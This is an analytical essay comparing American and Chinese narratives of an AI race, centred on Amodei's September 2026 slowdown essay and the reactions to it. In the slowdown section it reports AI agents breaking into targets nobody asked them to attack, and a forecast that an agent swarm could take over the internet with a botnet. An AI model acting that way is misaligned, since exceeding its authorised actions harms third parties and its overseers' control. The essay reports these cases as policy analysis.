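Aschenbrenner expected AGI as early as 2027, and superintelligence soon afterwards, once automated researchers had set off an intelligence explosion. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, disagreed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His claim that the idea had been proven wrong looks much weaker after what AI systems did in mathematics and hacking in the summer of 2026, though neither feat shows that superintelligence is close.

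Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would be a decisive advantage, giving countries that have it "complete dominance" over those without it. Amodei argues more cautiously that if China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the best models, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI can help to build smarter AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Five days later, Trump told reporters more vaguely that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

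Bessent's alarm has also varied with the occasion. In April 2026 he warned that the American lead was only three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In late May he told a White House briefing that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. He made his September remarks when many Americans were objecting to data centres near their homes, and The Straits Times suggests he had those critics in mind.

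The best-known advocates of the claim that China is trying to build superintelligence present it as a forecast rather than a report of fact. Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He thought China could then build larger data centres than the United States, because it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total. He also thought it could steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. Amodei's essay is about whether China could get the chips, and it doesn't depend on what Beijing has decided to do. Sam Altman of OpenAI went further in 2017 when, according to Transformer, he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

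Aschenbrenner argues that a Chinese victory would be intolerable because a dictator with superintelligence might rule for ever. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts, but this one could rely on robot police and soldiers that never disobey. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, but he thinks their record makes the risk too great. Amodei points to the Chinese government's human rights violations and aggression abroad, but says he doesn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. In its submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's office's website.

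The argument about robot soldiers applies to any leader who commands them, including an American president. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and hopes the American constitutional tradition will contain it.

### What staying ahead would require

The advocates agree that the United States must lead but disagree about how. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the laboratories from spies and keep the largest computing clusters on American soil. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he also proposed that the government take over the leading laboratories. Amodei wants strictly enforced export controls, which he considers the only way to keep millions of chips from China. In November 2024 Congress's advisory commission, the USCC, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, and used the rivalry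 to ask for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His officials mostly measure this by market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's. Selling chips to China can count as progress under that definition, but under Amodei's it gives up the main American advantage.

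The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the five steps leave out. The first is that the winner can control what it builds. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, supports a "Free World" victory but acknowledges that any winner would still face existential dangers. Aschenbrenner thinks a comfortable lead makes control easier. In his view, a two-year lead would let America pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to work on safety, which it could not do with a two-month lead. Dubach counters that later research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about control.

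The other assumption is that the rivals can't agree to stop. Bessent said in September, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country could secretly start a crash programme and be far ahead within months. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, predicts that Beijing would sign an arms control agreement and then cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to its terms.

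Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. Bessent seems to hold a similar view. In May he said he doubted there would be AI talks at all if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This makes an agreement hard to reach while the race is close, which is when it would be most useful. The leader wants a bigger lead before negotiating, and the follower hopes for better terms after catching up.

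### How the framing spread

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, dates American fears of losing an AI race to the Chinese State Council's 2017 AI plan. A defence contractor and a think tank soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Mark Zuckerberg argued against regulation when he testified to senators in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warning that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

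Companies that sell to the military had a different reason to mention China, since it could help them win contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The lobbying may have helped, but AI also improved enough in those years to interest militaries without it. In January 2025 Wang ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

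The race framing came to focus on AGI under Biden. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. People with links to the commission and to CSET then joined the administration, which introduced its export controls in October 2022. Some of them had come to the subject through research on existential risk. After ChatGPT appeared that November, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. One of those officials, Tarun Chhabra, now runs national security policy at Anthropic, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Transformer, which discloses that the foundation Open Philanthropy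 is its main funder, adds that the foundation also funded CSET and RAND, another influential think tank.

Under Trump, companies have used China mostly as a reason to deregulate. They had already made this argument in California in 2024, when a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour the industry. But companies disagree about whether America wins by selling its chips widely, as Nvidia says, or by withholding them, as Anthropic says. Appealing to the race can't settle this dispute because both companies do it, and each has reached the conclusion that suits its business.

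These advocates may still be sincere. Transformer concedes that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay, which gives him a stake in its thesis, but people also invest in what they believe. Better evidence of sincerity comes from the economics blog Noahpinion, which points out that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, even though a slowdown would give upstarts time to catch up. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a slowdown that bound everyone might instead protect the leaders' positions. And even if all three men sincerely fear AI, they could do so without believing that China is racing to superintelligence.

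It is easier to test whether officials believe the race framing, because they control policy. An administration convinced that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead would be unlikely to license the sale of H200 chips to Chinese companies. Sacks responds that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own. But that dependence would take years to benefit the United States, and if superintelligence arrives in 2027, the chips will have helped China during the most important period.

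### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of brilliant scientists, who might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, using weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

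His numbers allow a rough check. If superintelligence makes technology advance r times as fast as usual, and the follower gets it L years after the leader, the gap in ordinary years of progress is about

G = r · L

A century of progress in a decade means r = 10. A lead of two or three years then gives a technological gap of 20 to 30 years, similar to the gap in the Gulf War. But the lead of three to six months that Bessent worried about in April gives a gap of only two and a half to five years. Wealthy armies often have an edge of that size over their opponents without being able to dictate terms to a great power. For a lead of months to be decisive, r must be much larger. Aschenbrenner considers this case, in which the intelligence explosion takes only months. The dispute over decisive advantage is therefore largely about how fast AI can improve itself and how quickly inventions can become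 working weapons.

The second difficulty is delay, which the Gulf War comparison hides because the coalition's weapons had already been through years of testing, production and training by 1991. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this delay, with the economy growing by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year, an economy is about 69 percent larger after two years and nearly 14 times its original size after ten. That growth would overwhelm a rival within a decade, as he says, but not in the first months, when the leader would need it if the follower was close behind.

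Hacking is the most plausible fast route to military advantage because it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that early superintelligence could shut down an enemy's armed forces through their computers. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It took great effort and only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A superintelligence could presumably do far better, but the attacker would also have to exploit the confusion before the victim recovered.

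Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities. An attacker would have to disable or intercept nearly every warhead on the first attempt, and couldn't rehearse against the real target.

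Matt Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists "have a very hard time getting behind" the idea that superintelligence would let China destroy America's nuclear forces and keep it subservient for good. Sheehan shares their doubts, though he accepts that both countries feel pressure to race because each fears the other won't stop. He doesn't name the specialists, and their expertise is in today's weapons, so they might underestimate technologies that don't exist yet. But the burden of proof is on those who claim that deterrence will fail, and so far they have offered only scenarios. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats a superintelligent "wonder weapon" as a real possibility, which is more defensible than Aschenbrenner's claim that "it would simply be no contest".

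A rival could also try to stop the leader. Wang, who ran the newspaper advertisement, Schmidt, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argue in a paper that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face threats of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, leading the race is most dangerous just before superintelligence is reached.

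The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* objects that AI improves continuously, with no threshold at which a country has won. That has been true so far, but gradual progress can still produce a widening gap if each advance speeds up the next. Imitation would narrow that gap. On the day of Bessent's warning, American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If followers can learn that much from a leader's products, leads will be short unless the leader keeps its best models to itself. Aschenbrenner's own fear of theft also suggests that a lead may not last, since a country that can copy the winning model isn't permanently behind.

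### Who would receive the abundance?

The race framing includes a promise of abundance much larger than anything in AI Plus. Amodei suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Altman has written about intelligence becoming almost free. Musk expects work to become optional and speaks of a "universal high income". Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, gave Thompson an explanation for these visions that he called "sort of a hot take". He thinks the people building AI in the West are trying to create the future they read about when young, in novels such as Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*.

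The promises differ in whom they include. In its official summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration says that winning will bring "a new era of human flourishing" for "the American people". In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen. This is a more definite plan for sharing than Beijing has produced, but the payments would go only to Americans. A Kenyan or Chinese worker who lost a job because of the same models would get cheaper goods but none of the tax money.

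Amodei writes that "everyone should be able to benefit from AI", Chinese people included, and that export controls are meant only to prevent military dominance. This is hard to arrange because the same chips can run both military systems and medical research. In his 2024 essay, he also proposes using the benefits as a bargaining tool. As Transformer summarises it, an alliance of democracies would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic gains if they became liberal democracies, and would confront them with a superior military if they did not. Aschenbrenner proposes milder terms. He would promise China non-interference and the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if it accepted limits on the technology's spread, but only after China had lost the race. To Beijing, either offer would seem to leave China's prosperity to the winner's discretion.

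### Western objections

In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that race rhetoric is risky even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, later wrote in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. Transformer quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

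Transformer reports a small piece of evidence for that last point. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. We can't tell from one remark how much influence those people had to lose. The critique is also stronger against Aschenbrenner than against David Sacks, because the contest for market share that David Sacks describes exists whether or not China wants AGI.

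404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* denies that the only options are an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one, though its writer would prefer the American one. European leaders also want a place of their own in AI, but they often still call it a race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the race was far from over and argued for a European approach based on industrial uses, cooperation and open-source software. In her version, several competitors can do well, and none needs to reach superintelligence first.

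The sharpest break with the race framing has come from American politicians. According to Noahpinion, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for working on it. Barack Obama took a much milder position, urging Democrats to campaign on AI safety and jobs. Republican leaders have conceded less. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted "some guardrails" as long as America kept its edge, the Associated Press reported, while Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that winning would help to deal with the risks. Bessent told the executives who wanted a slowdown to slow down their own companies, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors long before it fell behind Chinese ones.

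## Where do the Chinese and Western narratives differ, and why?

In most American accounts, the AI race ends at superintelligence. Chinese planners describe decades of industrial growth in which AI keeps improving and there is no point at which one country has won. Because a country can lose a race permanently only if the race ends, this difference leads to several others.

| | Official Chinese narrative | Western race framing |
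|---|---|---|
| Goal | Growth and self-reliance through AI in every sector | Reaching AGI or superintelligence first |
| Finish line | None, only targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | Superintelligence, after which a lead may become permanent |
| What the loser suffers | Dependence on foreign technology and less say in the world | Military domination by the winner |
| Who benefits | The Chinese people, and poorer countries through open models | The winner's citizens and allies, and others on the winner's terms |
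| The state's role | Sets the direction, mobilises companies and regulates them | Clears obstacles for companies and keeps chips from China |
| Main danger | Political instability, foreign attack and exclusion from technology | A Chinese lead and, for some laboratory heads, loss of control |

Many people don't fit their column. On the first two rows, Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek are closer to Amodei than to the State Council. David Sacks, who measured victory by market share, and Ursula von der Leyen, who describes the race in industrial terms, are closer to Beijing's planners.

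### What the two narratives share

Both sides think AI will do much to decide national power. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, says both countries see it as one of the most important arenas of strategic competition, if not the most important. They differ in how decisive they think it will be. Xi compares AI to a lead goose that pulls other technologies along, whereas Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" implies that nothing else would matter.

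Each government also calls the other the aggressor. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies distil, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but developers often distil their own models, and the American agencies were objecting to the distillation of other companies' models without permission.

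Finally, both sides claim to act for humanity, and each presents its own country as the one humanity needs in charge. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi called for a "symphony of global cooperation" in July. Anthropic argues that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" so that they can shape the rules.

### The slowdown debate of September 2026

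On the day of the distillation charge, Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic. In a post that Cowhig reproduces from the *New York Times*, Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought the companies were rushing towards superhuman systems without adequate safeguards. He later told the BBC that the world needed a slowdown coordinated with China to avoid an international race, according to the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Washington for rules to slow development.

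Four days after Coxon's announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI development for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

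Pacing, as Amodei defines it, lets companies keep training models but gives them time to make each one safe and outsiders time to check. Each company would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

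He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he says that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He says projects associated with the Party would take risks with controlling AI that American companies avoid. If those projects succeeded anyway, he says, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

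He therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, unauthorised distillation and Chinese use of data centres abroad. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The botnet in his forecast would arrive sooner, so most of the extra lead might come after the period he fears most.

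Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the essay in general terms, but *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* ("China against the trend: 'spreading fear'"), a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, notes that they did not address the essay's demands on China. Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

Beijing's first reply was a *Global Times* editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of hiding an agenda. *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) ("Official Chinese outlet accuses the US"), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, summarizes the alleged agenda as strangling Chinese development first and only then negotiating a slowdown. The editorial acknowledged some danger from AI, arguing that excluding China would raise "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according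 to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

The next day a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the essay. In KPBS's English version, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody. Prensa Libre's Spanish version has *discursos de amenaza* ("threat talk") in place of "fearmongering". The English sounds like a dismissal of warnings about AI, but the Spanish could also refer to talk of China as a threat. Amodei's essay contains both. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke took the remark as a rebuff to American fears of extinction. She may be right, but Guo's words are too ambiguous to confirm it.

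On 24 September, as Xi arrived at the White House, *Global Times* published the fullest version of the Chinese argument, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reposted. According to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the US officials who refused to slow AI and the companies that wanted to do so shared one aim. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said officials wanted to preserve American supremacy, while companies used talk of a slowdown to stop rivals catching up. "No company will actually slow down", he added. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, thought Americans expected others to treat them as they would treat others. None of the three is an AI scientist, and the two trade researchers'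 background may help explain why they saw a trade dispute.

### What each side assumes about the other

The Chinese critics assume that powerful Americans say what serves their interests and use professed beliefs as cover. According to Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), political analysts in Beijing read the same blogs and posts as their American counterparts, but look to balance sheets and opinion polls for the real motive. They also often suspect a coordinated plot, a habit Zhang traces to the Mao era. At a conference in Seoul, she explained Amodei's democratic case for chip controls to a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance, who was baffled that there was nothing more to it.

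Someone who starts from that assumption will look for another explanation for an extinction warning, and can find one in the same essay's support for chip controls. The critics are right that Amodei wants to hold China back, and he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". But he said so openly in a published essay, so it is odd to call this a "hidden agenda".

The claim of a shared plan is much weaker. Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up, but Trump has been willing to sell it H200 chips, and his administration has refrained from sanctioning companies accused of systematic distillation. Coxon blamed his former employers and wanted China included. If slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, Americans also have no way to disprove the claim. A fairer test would be whether an American would accept a slowdown that reduced the United States' lead.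 By his own account, Amodei would not. Coxon may, and the Chinese critics have no good explanation for him.

Amodei assumes that AI will soon decide who wins wars. If so, losing the lead is worse than almost any risk of keeping it. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, objects that "lead" is too vague to support this. He argues that one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones, and that military advantage depends on having a specific ability the opponent cannot counter. He also accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable in general but obedient to China. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei considers both a China that loses control of AI and one that keeps it.

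Amodei's contrast between reckless Chinese projects and American companies that are "carefully preventing" the dangers is harder to defend, because his own case for pacing depends on an American company's failure. He also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He gives reasons to distrust the Party's use of AI, but the incidents he cites don't show that Chinese laboratories are worse at controlling it.

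ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions another assumption many Americans make, that China would simply continue if the United States slowed down. It estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow the Americans closely. It compares these laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they distil American models, adopt efficiencies that American laboratories have already proven, and train on similar data at lower cost. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would lose some of that help.

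A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let L be the American lead in months, d the months of progress the United States gives up, and k the fraction of that delay that China suffers as well. Then

remaining lead = L − d · (1 − k)

If the lead is 6.5 months and k is 0, the common assumption for k, the United States can give up only 6.5 months. It can give up the one year Amodei hopes for and still lead only if k is above about 0.46. For two years, k must be above about 0.73. ChinaTalk doesn't estimate k, which would vary with the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept developing models but released them later, the author expects the real gap to hold or even widen. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

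This also helps explain why the essay drew opposite complaints. A *Global Times* editorial, which concentrated on the chip controls, called it containment. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took Trump's side, and the "gift" in its title is the slowdown. If k is high, the gift is small because an American slowdown would also hold China back, and Chinese critics can object to that effect even if nobody intended it.

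Amodei seems to underestimate how asking for both safety coordination and export controls looks from Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, if Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while denying it computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei's partial answer is that agreements can start small, with bans on certain dangerous uses or tests for acute risks, and should be verifiable or limited enough that cheating would bring no overwhelming military advantage. He again asked for both coordination and export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Combining the two is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while Western controls on technology exports remained in force. But the Soviet Union had rough nuclear parity when it signed the main treaties, whereas Amodei wants the United States to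 negotiate from as large a lead as possible.

### Why do they see AI so differently?

One explanation, from Matt Sheehan, is that Americans are anchored to AGI, while Chinese leaders see AI as a tool for many industries. Thompson compares the two attitudes to monotheism and polytheism, with AI as one of several Chinese bets alongside cars and energy. But Sheehan also says that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, so the comparison is somewhat out of date. He says that Americans worried about safety were drawn to their conclusion long ago, while China "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind", though he doesn't claim that those Americans are wrong.

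Sheehan's account fits how Chinese officials talk about AGI, but not how Chinese commentators talk about American motives. The *Global Times* experts interpreted every position in the American debate as evidence of containment. Sheehan's account also describes the difference better than it explains it, because it leaves open why Americans settled on AGI.

Jordan Schneider's point about science fiction such as Banks's novels could explain Altman's and Musk's visions of abundance, but it has little to do with why Bessent fears China. Chinese engineers know the genre too. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek used *Cyberpunk 2077* to argue against American companies, so a taste for science fiction doesn't lead everyone to the same view of AI.

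Commercial interest may explain more of Washington's narrative. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. Lobbying can spread a belief among politicians, but it does not explain well why researchers hold that belief privately or resign over it.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab looks instead at each country's resources. She finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect "embodied" AGI, human-level intelligence that emerges slowly as machines act in the physical world and learn from the results. Silicon Valley is more likely to expect a sudden intelligence explosion inside software. The American route requires vast computing power. The United States has 74 percent of the world's compute, according to a White House figure that Kumari cites, and roughly 16 times as much as China, according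 to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Chinese route requires robots, factories and parts suppliers, areas where China is strong.

The two routes also imply different speeds. With enough chips, a program can run thousands of experiments at once. Robots learn more slowly because they have to wait for objects to move, and they wear out or break, although simulation can replace some of the practice. People who think intelligence depends on physical experience therefore have good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could take only months. This idea is convenient for China, which is short of chips, and Di Dongsheng offers a popular version of it when he prefers patient craftsmen to Daoists awaiting enlightenment.

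Qian's explanation seems the most useful for scientists because it explains both sides with one cause. Liang is an exception, since he has chosen the software route even though DeepSeek is short of chips. A chip shortage may push Chinese researchers towards robots without determining what they believe.

She also warns that if each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already controls, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building. This concern matters even if she is only partly right. An American analyst who looks only for enormous data centres could overlook a Chinese effort based on robots, and someone in Beijing who thinks real intelligence needs a body might underrate a software-only system.

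The way the Party makes policy may matter more to its leaders than any theory of intelligence. Zhang points to the "mass line", the Party's doctrine that theory becomes policy only after officials have gathered the people's experience and the leadership has drawn conclusions from it. Applied to AI, this means spreading the technology under supervision, watching what happens and then deciding on rules. She infers that fears of hypothetical harms in another country won't lead China to hold back a potentially useful technology.

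The habit has exceptions. Chinese regulators drafted rules for generative AI only five months after ChatGPT appeared, before they could have gathered much experience of it, and their safety framework covers the largely hypothetical risk of machines escaping human control. Impatience with hypothetical dangers is also not unique to China. Trump shares it, though he does not draw on the mass line.

### What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

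These explanations mostly concern different people. Qian's is about scientists, Schneider's about founders, and Zhang's about the Party, so more than one could be true. They still make testable predictions.

If resources shape beliefs, Chinese scientists should become more interested in a software explosion as they get more chips, and robot companies in both countries should be the keenest on embodied AGI. Researchers could compare Chinese papers from before and after the American chip controls of October 2022, but ChatGPT came out the following month, so it would be hard to separate the effects of losing chips and of seeing what language models could do. Comparing Chinese laboratories that have many chips with those that have few would avoid this problem, though a laboratory may seek chips because it already believes in the software route.

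If Sheehan is right, Americans will connect a new result to AGI whatever their employer makes, and Chinese officials will connect it to industry even when Chinese laboratories have plenty of compute. A survey could test Schneider's idea by asking researchers in both countries what they read when young and when they expect AGI. The novels probably matter if Chinese readers of Banks expect the same future as American readers of Banks, but if they agree with other Chinese researchers instead, the difference between the countries has some other cause.

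Commercial motives are easiest to detect when a person's beliefs and financial interests favor different policies. Amodei's proposals are a mixed case, because a slowdown would hurt Anthropic somewhat, while curbs on Chinese competitors would help it. Internal company documents would be better evidence of his motives than another essay.

A serious AI accident inside China would be the clearest test of the mass line. If the Party learns mainly from its own experience, it should tighten its rules much more after that accident than after an equally alarming one in America.

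## Is China racing to build AGI?

A country is racing to build AGI if it tries to get there before its rivals and gives up other things to do so. Chinese scientists may imagine AGI differently from Silicon Valley, but that doesn't tell us whether China is racing. Much of the dispute comes from writers focusing on different groups within China. Founders might want AGI while the state pays for factory robots, or the leadership might want it while companies pursue customers, and neither the state nor the companies can build it without chips. The question therefore has three parts: whether the leadership aims at AGI, whether the companies do, and whether money and computing power go toward it.

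### What the leadership wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China isn't racing to build AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers think today's models are a promising step towards AGI but probably won't reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. They did want an economy that no longer depends on cheap exports, and AI adoption could help with that. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large, Manhattan Project-style investment. They also cited a 2025 law promising private companies stronger rights as a sign of looser state control. The law is weak evidence about whether China is racing, because private companies are running the American race too.

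Some official behaviour supports the view that China is not racing to build AGI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition", according to ChinaTalk. In 2023 regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot to the public, whereas a government in a race would probably have approved it faster.

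The Jamestown Foundation thinks the Party treats spreading AI through the economy and building AGI as two halves of one strategy. In this account, adoption brings revenue and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China control of the core technology. If Jamestown is right, the use of AI in factories and hospitals is not evidence that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. Jamestown traces the goal of building AGI to the State Council's 2017 plan, whose research goals included theory for "general" AI, and to 2020, when the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI under Zhu Song-Chun.

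The logic is sound, since a government can want both, but the documents are less convincing. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) with industry-specific ones, and Jamestown concludes that AGI had become central to industrial strategy. But "general" in that sentence only distinguishes a model like Qwen from one made for steel mills. Jamestown also treats the AI Plus targets for smart devices and agents as a benchmark for "applied AGI", although a phone with a good assistant might count towards them. The five-year plan is better evidence because it uses the term AGI, but the instruction is only to explore paths to it.

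Local governments use the term 通用人工智能 much more freely. In 2023 Beijing's city government promised to pool computing power from several clouds, build open datasets, fund research on large models and look for new routes to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for "general AI", held a national contest with more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who moved their projects there. Inner Mongolia, which has many data centres to fill, held a contest for more than 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering five kinds of AGI research, including embodied and scientific intelligence.

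Beijing's and Shanghai's programmes include real research on general intelligence. Anhui's looks more like an effort to attract companies, and ChinaTalk notes that the details of the local plans are mostly about health care, city services and driverless cars. Because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, an official can fund an ordinary application of a general-purpose model and call it AGI.

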